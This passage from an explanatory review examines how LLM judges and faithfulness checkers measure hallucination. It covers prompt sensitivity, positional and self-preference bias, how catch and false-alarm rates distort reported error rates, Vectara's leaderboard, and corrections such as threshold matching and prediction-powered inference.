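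*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o tended to favour its own knowledge in cases where it disagreed with human annotators, and suggests that stronger models may make this worse. But that suggestion rests on how GPT-5.2 handles conflicting information when answering questions, which is weaker evidence about judging than the direct test of GPT-5.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested current judges on evidence that was true, fictional or false. Nine open models turned short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences, and the judges rated the sentences' faithfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers rated 648 of the outputs themselves.

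Kimi K3, the researchers' main judge, rated texts higher than humans did, by 0.35 points for those based on true inputs, 0.25 for fictional inputs and 0.16 for false ones. On the full dataset, Kimi rated texts based on false inputs only 0.05 points below those based on true ones. Its uneven bias could account for all of that difference, although the human-rated sample isn't directly comparable with the full dataset because the researchers chose it to include a wide range of scores.

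The choice of judge mattered more. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the same difference was 0.18 points, which would have looked like clear evidence that models are less faithful to information they disbelieve. DeepSeek's agreement with the human ratings (weighted kappa) was 0.56 on the sample used to tune its prompt but only 0.35 on new examples. Kimi's was 0.71 on both, and Claude Opus 5's was the highest, at 0.78 and 0.76.

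Prior knowledge may not be the reason for Kimi's bias. The facts were obscure, and the judges couldn't reliably identify the false inputs when Kochelka and colleagues asked them to. Another possible reason is that sentences about randomly swapped people and places read oddly.

### The wording of the judge's prompt

Changing a judge's prompt can affect its verdicts more than switching to a newer model. *The FACTS Leaderboard* compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 320 responses, 68 of which were not grounded in their documents. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

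| Judge | Prompt | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | old | 20 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | old | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | new | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | new | 33 | 42 |

With the old prompt, GPT-5 caught no more errors than GPT-4o. With a slightly modified prompt, it caught more than twice as many errors as before, but also rejected almost four times as many good responses. The benchmark's two current judges still each missed about a third to a half of the ungrounded responses.

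The range was even wider in the first version of the benchmark. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* tested seven prompts with each judge on about 400 responses. With one prompt, GPT-4o accepted 61 of 62 ungrounded responses. With another, it accepted only 11 of them but rejected 39% of the grounded responses. A change in faithfulness scores may therefore come from a change in the judge's prompt.

### Long sources, scattered evidence and document order

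To handle long sources, Mujahid and colleagues found the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, scored the summary sentence against each one and kept the highest score. They then repeated this with one or two neighbouring sentences included on each side.

On the legal summaries, adding two neighbours on each side as context raised AlignScore's average from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.60, but SummaC-ZS's only from 0.36 to 0.39. The summaries were identical each time, so an AlignScore result on a long document means little unless you know how much context was used.

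The paper calls these higher scores improvements, but it has no human labels to show that the extra acceptances were right. The fiction summaries provide a rough check because experts wrote them. MiniCheck gave them an average of only 0.19 even with the most context, and UniEval gave them 0.70. Experts are unlikely to have invented most of what they wrote, so MiniCheck probably rejected many supported sentences. A sentence summarizing a whole plot may have no single passage that supports it.

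In the legal and fiction collections, scores also tended to fall for sentences that resembled many parts of the source, which fits the same explanation. But many metrics' scores rose for such sentences in the computer science collection, where several papers may repeat the same point.

*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) compares metrics with human labels from eight collections, whose sources averaged roughly 800 to 7,600 words. GPT-4o had an average balanced accuracy of 64.1% when given the full source. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 59.6% with its usual fixed-length chunks and 63.3% when the researchers split the text at natural boundaries, such as those between articles or sections.

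They then changed the order of the documents or sections, placing the ones most similar to the summary at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. This shouldn't have affected the verdicts, since the content stayed the same, but GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on a set of news summaries rose from 52.2% with the original order to 60.0% with the most similar articles first, the largest change on any of the five collections tested.

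That set had only 90 summaries, so a few changed verdicts could produce a difference of this size. Wan and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that the judge does worst when the key material is in the middle. Average accuracy was 61.7% with the material there, 63.3% with it at the beginning and 63.1% with it at the end. Checking each document separately and keeping the highest score avoids any effect of order, and for GPT-4o it lowered accuracy by less than a point.

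One of the eight collections, DiverseSumm, contains summaries of news articles that conflict with one another. GPT-4o scored 57.4% on it and MiniCheck at most 55.2%, not far above guessing. The conflicts may explain these low scores, but the length of the sources could also, since DiverseSumm's are the longest. GPT-4o did about as badly on scientific papers, at 57.6%. If conflict is the problem, keeping the highest score won't help, because that rule ignores contradicting text.

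### Judges that favour their own model's text

Operators often use the same model to write and judge answers. When Levy and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it scored its own answers slightly higher on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. GPT-5.1 could be favouring its own answers, or it could be a more lenient judge of all answers.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* reports that its three judges rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than other models' responses. This doesn't prove that the judges are biased, because their own responses may really be better. GPT-4o rated Gemini 1.5 Pro's responses above its own, at 74.6% against 73.8%, and no judge in the Vectara researchers' comparison put its own responses first.

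Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated these explanations by using human ratings. Nine models each answered 596 prompts, and the same models judged the answers on six qualities, including faithfulness. Three trained people rated every answer on the same qualities. The researchers then fitted this equation:

judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error

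α is a constant, δ is how lenient the judge is in general, and β is how closely it follows the human ratings. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra score the judge gives its own answers. "Family" is 1 if another model from the same developer's series wrote the answer. η adjusts for the quality being rated.

As judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high overall, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured models from their own families. The results for faithfulness were mixed. Mistral Large favoured its own answers more on faithfulness than on other qualities, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The typical effect was about 0.02, and most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. That is enough to reverse the order of close models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were only about 0.02 apart.

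Noise in the human ratings may have inflated these estimates. The three raters' agreement (alpha) averaged only 0.28. When the human scores are noisy, the equation can't fully correct for real differences in quality, so part of a good model's real advantage looks like favouritism. Replacing the human scores with those of models from other families gave similar results, which makes noise less likely to be the whole explanation.

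Newer judges still tend to favor responses from related models, at least for general answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people and 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge preferred that model's responses more than people did. The effect was strongest for naturalness and overall quality, so it may be weaker for a narrow question such as whether a passage supports a claim.

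Answer length may also cause errors. Ten of the twelve judges in that study chose the longer response more often than people did. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found that longer answers got higher scores, but the link disappeared once they accounted for human ratings. Their judges were older and rated answers one at a time, which may explain the difference.

### Supported answers that leave things out

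Support metrics don't penalize omissions, such as the dizziness missing from Answer A, and asking a model to be complete doesn't necessarily prevent them. In another test with the Formula 1 data, Santillana replaced the original neutral instructions with ones that told five models to state every fact the data supported. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, while average precision rose from 0.84 to 0.87, with increases for four models and no change for the fifth. A developer who checked only the faithfulness score would have seen the new prompt as an improvement.

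FACTS Grounding's rule against evasive responses removes the worst of them. In the first version, it lowered systems' scores by 1 to 5 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. But the rule disqualified a response only if all three judges agreed that it failed to address the request.

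## Can a metric's score be read as an error rate or used to rank systems?

When a checker flags 13% of a system's claims, the share that is actually unsupported can be far lower or far higher, even if the checker is good.

In Hobbs and Hinson's test on RAGTruth, people had labelled 15,102 claims as supported and 1,269 as unsupported. Reader A, one of the decision models in GauntletScore, accepted 92.7% of the supported claims and flagged 78.9% of the unsupported ones. These rates imply that it flagged about 2,103 claims, of which 1,102 were supported and 1,001 unsupported, so fewer than half of its flags were correct. Counting every flagged claim as an error would give an error rate of 12.8%, compared with the 7.8% that people found.

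The rate a checker reports depends on its catch rate (the share of unsupported claims it flags), its false-alarm rate (the share of supported claims it flags) and how common unsupported claims are:

reported rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

For Reader A, the reported error rate is 0.0775 × 0.789 + 0.9225 × 0.073 = 0.128. Missed errors lower the reported rate and false alarms raise it. For Reader A, the two cancel out when about 26% of the claims are unsupported. The reported rate is too high when errors are rarer than that and too low when they are more common. A system that never made an unsupported claim would still have a reported error rate of 7.3%.

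The catch rate and false-alarm rate also vary with the kind of text. The rates in this table are calculated from Hobbs and Hinson's figures.

| Checker and text | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Reported error rate | Error rate found by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A, RAG responses | 78.9% | 7.3% | 12.8% | 7.8% |
| GauntletScore, RAG responses | 90.8% | 15.1% | 21.0% | 7.8% |
| Reader A, interview summaries | 47.1% | 2.3% | 12.9% | 23.7% |

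Reader A estimates almost the same error rate for the RAG responses and the interview summaries, although unsupported claims are three times as common in the summaries. On the RAG responses, GauntletScore has a higher balanced accuracy than Reader A (87.8% against 85.8%) but estimates the error rate much less accurately, because it wrongly flags twice as many supported claims and over 90% of the claims are supported. Balanced accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a checker will estimate an error rate.

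Checkers also make systems look more alike than they are. If a checker has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate for two systems, the gap between their reported error rates is the true gap multiplied by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. For Reader A on RAG responses, this multiplier is 0.72. If a developer cut a system's true error rate from 4% to 2%, the reported rate would fall only from 10.2% to 8.7%, and the developer might conclude that the change had achieved little.

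The two systems would still be in the right order. With enough answers, a checker ranks systems wrongly only if its catch rate or false-alarm rate differs from one system to another.

### Similar accuracy, different error rates

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested whether checkers with similar accuracy give similar results. They ran GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, and three versions of MiniCheck on the development set of LLM-AggreFact. They split its RAGTruth data into four parts, which gave them 14 datasets in total.

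The two best evaluators, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had almost the same average balanced accuracy but often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims both flagged by the number at least one flagged. This overlap was below 50% on five datasets and below 65% on nine. If two evaluators each flag 90 claims, an overlap of 50% means they share 60. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a system gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the evaluator.

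Two metrics can also have similar accuracy but make different kinds of mistakes. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo had a balanced accuracy of 60.8% and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had 60.0%. GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted 53% and rejected 67%.

These differences affect the estimated error rates. The next table shows the results for one system that summarized interviews. On this dataset, the three evaluators had balanced accuracies between 68% and 72%.

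| | People | GPT-4-turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences | 19.2% | 6.3% | 15.7% | 31.4% |
| Summaries with an unsupported sentence | 49.0% | 19.2% | 40.4% | 78.8% |

People found at least one unsupported sentence in about half of the summaries. The share would be one in five using GPT-4-turbo's labels and four in five using MiniCheck-RoBERTa's. These estimates are less accurate for whole summaries than for single sentences because one false alarm is enough to flag a summary. A checker that misses most errors gives too low a share, since it passes a bad summary whenever it misses every error in it.

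Such mistakes can mislead researchers about whether a task still needs work. Godbole and Jia define the room left for improvement, or "headroom", as the lowest error rate among the tested systems. On the interview summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated headroom by 12.3 points and MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimated it by 11.2.

### When the checker's errors differ between systems

Of these datasets, the question-answering part of RAGTruth is closest to ordinary RAG. This table gives the share of each system's claims that people and two evaluators judged unsupported.

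| System | People | GPT-4-turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.9% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.6% | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.0% | 22.8% | 24.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.0% | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.4% | 23.4% | 23.9% |

Both evaluators correctly ranked the two GPT models well ahead of the others. But people found less than half as many errors from Llama 2 70B as from Mistral 7B, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged slightly more from Llama 2 70B than from Mistral 7B.

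If the human labels are right, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had a much higher false-alarm rate on Llama 2 70B's claims than on GPT-3.5's. It flagged 26.2% of Llama 2 70B's claims, but at most 3.6% of all that model's claims were unsupported, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 23% of the supported ones. For GPT-3.5, the false-alarm rate was at most about 8%, even if every flagged claim was supported. If the annotators missed many of Llama's errors, the evaluators were more accurate than they seem.

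The discrepancy is even larger on ExpertQA. People judged 22.1% of claims to be unsupported for a GPT-4 system that wrote its answers and then searched for sources, and 20.3% for one that read retrieved documents before answering. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's figures were 74.8% and 18.7%. The human labels may be partly responsible. If the experts used their own knowledge to accept correct statements, they would have been most lenient towards a system whose sources often didn't contain the answer.

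To see how such errors affect rankings, Godbole and Jia compared pairs of systems on the eight datasets that had at least six systems. They tested each pair for a statistically significant difference, once with the human labels and once with an evaluator's verdicts. They report that, on average, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B got 20% wrong.

Almost all of these mistakes were about whether two systems differed, not which was better. For example, human judgements showed no significant difference between the systems in any of the 15 pairs that summarized interviews, but GPT-4-turbo's judgements showed significant differences in five of those pairs. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a result close to the cut-off for significance can fall on either side by chance. Godbole and Jia's detailed results include one reversal of a significant human ranking, by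 MiniCheck-RoBERTa on the question-answering data, although they state that there were none. The two best evaluators had no reversals.

An evaluator's accuracy on single claims was also a poor guide to how well it ranked systems. On six datasets with six systems each, the average Kendall's tau between the evaluator's ranking and the human one was 0.84 for GPT-4-turbo, 0.80 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.67 for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. GPT-3.5-turbo ranked systems better than Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B even though its average balanced accuracy was more than four points lower. With only six systems, swapping one pair changes tau by 0.13, so the TREC comparisons, with up to 45 systems, are better evidence about rankings in general.

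### Why more answers don't fix the problem

Godbole and Jia found such a tendency by sorting claims by overlap, the share of a claim's word pairs that also appeared in the document. All the evaluators accepted fewer supported claims when overlap was low and missed more unsupported claims when it was high. For summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap.

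A system that copies most of its text therefore gets fewer false alarms than one that explains the same evidence in its own words. The copying system's occasional errors are also harder for the checker to detect.

Splitting long documents causes a similar bias against systems that combine distant passages. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and on chunks of about 500 words. On documents long enough to split, chunking reduced the share of claims the model accepted by an average of 6 percentage points. The effect was largest on WiCE, the set of Wikipedia claims, where the model accepted 84% of the supported claims with whole documents and 63% with chunks.

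Godbole and Jia also identified the claims whose word pairs were spread over several chunks. On 8 of 11 datasets, chunking changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims from supported to unsupported. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. When one chunk contained as many of a claim's word pairs as the whole document did, the verdict usually stayed the same.

### What Vectara's leaderboard measures

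Vectara's well-known leaderboard publishes a checker's output as an error rate. A model summarizes each of more than 7,700 articles, and the checker, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. The "hallucination rate" is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The articles, which Vectara keeps private, cover fields such as law, medicine and finance, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara instructs the model to use only the article, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary below 20% of the article's length.

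When Vectara introduced this version of the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. In October 2026, the newest flagship models still had higher rates (6.5% to 19.2%) than GPT-4.1 (5.6%). Hobbs and Hinson point out that Gemini 4 Argon also had a higher rate (12.1%) than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.0%).

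Chance can't explain gaps of this size. With 7,700 articles, the 95% margin of error for a rate of 10% is about 0.7 points.

The newest models may really be less faithful on this task. Many of them reason before they answer, which may lead them to add conclusions that the passage doesn't state. In the drug-trial example, a model might calculate that about 5% of patients on the drug stopped taking it. A reader might find the figure useful, but Vectara's prompt forbids inference, so counting it as an error would be consistent with the instructions.

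Another possibility is that HHEM wrongly flags more of the newer models' summaries. Godbole and Jia didn't test HHEM, but the evaluators they did test penalized paraphrase and the combining of distant facts, which capable models may do more often. This would explain the ranking only if HHEM's false-alarm rate varied a great deal between models. The rate can't be much above 6% for GPT-4.1, because HHEM flagged only 5.6% of that model's summaries. At the same rate, most of the flagged summaries from the model at 19.2% would contain real errors. Differences that large are possible, since Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's false-alarm rate was at least 23% for Llama 2 70B and at most about 8% for GPT-3.5.

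Summary length could also affect the rate, because a longer summary has more chances to contain an error. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, so readers can check whether models with high rates write longer summaries.

Refusals are a smaller complication. The rate covers only the articles that a model agrees to summarize, and Vectara separately reports what share of the articles that is. If a model with a rate of 5.6% declined 5% of the articles and would have made an error on every one of them, including them would raise its rate to 10.3%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* acknowledges that a model could also get a low rate by copying sentences from the article.

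Vectara reports higher rates for long articles and for complex ones, such as technical manuals. Difficult text could cause the models to make more errors, HHEM to raise more false alarms, or both, so this result doesn't help to choose between the explanations.

The only direct comparison with human rankings is for the older leaderboard, which used shorter articles and the open version of HHEM. Vectara's researchers compared its ranking of ten models with the ranking from FaithBench's human labels, counting all three types of annotated error. The two rankings differed on 16 of the 45 pairs of models, a Kendall's tau of about 0.29. FaithJudge's ranking differed from the human one on only six pairs.

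That comparison puts HHEM at a disadvantage because HHEM was one of the detectors used to select FaithBench's few dozen hard articles, and FaithJudge was given human labels for other summaries of the same articles. Even outside that comparison, HHEM's accuracy gives little reason to trust small gaps between scores. The open version averaged 65.8% balanced accuracy across four sets of summaries when it judged whole summaries. The current leaderboard uses a commercial version, which may do better.

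People could settle much of this by labelling a few hundred summaries from GPT-4.1 and one of the newest models. The sample would need to include summaries that HHEM accepted, because labelling only the flagged ones would miss every error it failed to catch.

### Changing the threshold

The simplest fix is to change the score a claim needs to pass. A developer labels some claims by hand and picks the threshold at which the checker flags the same share of them as people did. False alarms and misses then cancel out in the total, but the verdicts on individual claims may be no more accurate.

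Godbole and Jia tried this with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the four parts of RAGTruth. They set the threshold using one system's labelled claims, estimated the error rates of the other five systems, and repeated this with each system in turn. They also tested a threshold chosen for the best balanced accuracy, and a correction formula that doesn't change the threshold. The table gives the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between the estimated error rates and those based on human labels.

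| Task | No change | Threshold matched to human error rate | Threshold for best balanced accuracy | Correction formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Question answering | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 26.9 |

Matching the human error rate helped on every task. Choosing the threshold for balanced accuracy, which is common practice, made every estimate worse.

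Even the best method was off by 3.4 points on average on question answering, where the systems' true error rates ranged only from 0.6% to 8.4%. An error of that size could easily change the ranking of systems with similar error rates. The threshold also balances false alarms against misses at one error rate, so it becomes less accurate for systems much better or worse than the one used to set it.

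### Correcting the reported rate

The correction formula comes from solving the earlier equation for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The formula needs only yes-or-no verdicts, so it also works with a judge that doesn't return a score. For Reader A on the RAG responses, it gives (0.128 − 0.073) / (0.789 − 0.073) = 0.077, or 7.8% with unrounded inputs. The unrounded result equals the human figure because the catch rate and false-alarm rate come from the same claims.

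Rates from different text can make the result useless. If a developer applied Reader A's rates from the interview summaries to the same 12.8%, the formula would give (0.128 − 0.023) / (0.471 − 0.023), or 23%. The formula can also return impossible values. If Reader A flagged only 5% of a very faithful system's claims, the corrected rate would be −3%.

In Godbole and Jia's results, the formula did worst when they estimated the two rates from GPT-3.5, the system with the lowest human-judged error rate on three of the four tasks. On the CNN/DM summaries, the correction raised the average error from 4.5 points to 65.6. People had found only 0.8% of GPT-3.5's claims unsupported there, so the estimated catch rate depended on a few examples. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the system with the fewest errors.

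A corrected rate also needs a wider confidence interval than the raw one, because the catch rate and false-alarm rate are estimates too. Suppose a developer measured Reader A's rates on 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims. The corrected error rate would be 7.8%, but its 95% interval would run from about 1% to 14%, however many claims Reader A had judged. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because it applies to supported claims, which make up more than nine in ten of the total. When errors are rare, labelling more supported claims therefore narrows the interval more than labelling more unsupported ones.

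### Combining human labels with automatic verdicts

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the catch rate and false-alarm rate separately. Evaluators run the checker on every claim and have people label a random sample of the same claims. They then use the sample to measure how far the checker's total is off:

estimated rate = checker's rate on all claims + (human rate − checker's rate) on the sample

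Suppose people label 200 of the 16,371 RAG claims. They find 16 unsupported claims, or 8.0%, while Reader A flags 26 of the 200, or 13.0%. The estimate is 12.8% + (8.0% − 13.0%) = 7.8%. Even with a poor checker, the method has no systematic bias relative to the human labels, provided the sample is random and comes from the system under test.

ARES, a RAG evaluation framework released in 2023, uses this method in its scoring. It trains small language models on synthetic data to judge whether the retrieved text is relevant and whether the answer is faithful and relevant. It then uses a few hundred human labels to adjust the models' average scores and calculate confidence intervals.

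However, a checker doesn't always save labelling work. In the example, using Reader A with 200 human labels gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.0 points, while using the human labels alone gives 3.7 points. Reader A doesn't help because it disagrees with people on 8.4% of the claims, which is more than the error rate it is supposed to measure.

A refinement gives the checker less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

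estimated rate = human rate on the sample + *w* × (checker's rate on all claims − checker's rate on the sample)

Setting *w* = 1 gives the basic method, and *w* = 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight for Reader A is about 0.45, which reduces the margin to 3.0 points. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take nearly 300 of them, so running Reader A on all 16,371 claims saves about 100 human labels.

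### How many labels a comparison needs

Comparing systems takes more labels than estimating one system's error rate, because the checker's bias may differ between systems. Godbole and Jia recommend validating the checker on claims from both systems before saying that one hallucinates less than the other.

The number of labels needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. Detecting a difference between true error rates of 5% and 10% four times out of five takes about 430 human-labelled claims from each system, according to a standard calculation. Detecting a difference between 5% and 6% takes more than 8,000. A good checker can reduce these numbers, as Reader A did in the example, and so can testing both systems on the same questions. Claims from one answer tend to succeed or fail together, so 430 claims from 430 answers provide more information than 430 claims from 50 answers.

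A random sample is suitable for estimating an error rate, but it may include few of the claims that are hardest for a checker. Godbole and Jia therefore suggest an additional sample that includes claims with high and low word overlap, and claims that draw on distant parts of a long document. This second sample can show whether the checker penalizes a particular system's style, but it can't be used to calculate an overall error rate because it deliberately contains more difficult cases than a random sample would.

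Published results need to include the catch rate and false-alarm rate alongside balanced accuracy, so that readers can work out how a checker would behave when errors are rarer or more common. Hobbs and Hinson report both rates for every dataset, give confidence intervals for their main comparisons, and caution that a gap of a point or less between two checkers may not mean anything. Which kind of mistake is more acceptable depends on how the checker will be used. In their results, GauntletScore would catch about 150 more of the unsupported RAG claims than Reader A, but reviewers would have to read nearly 1,200 more false alarms.
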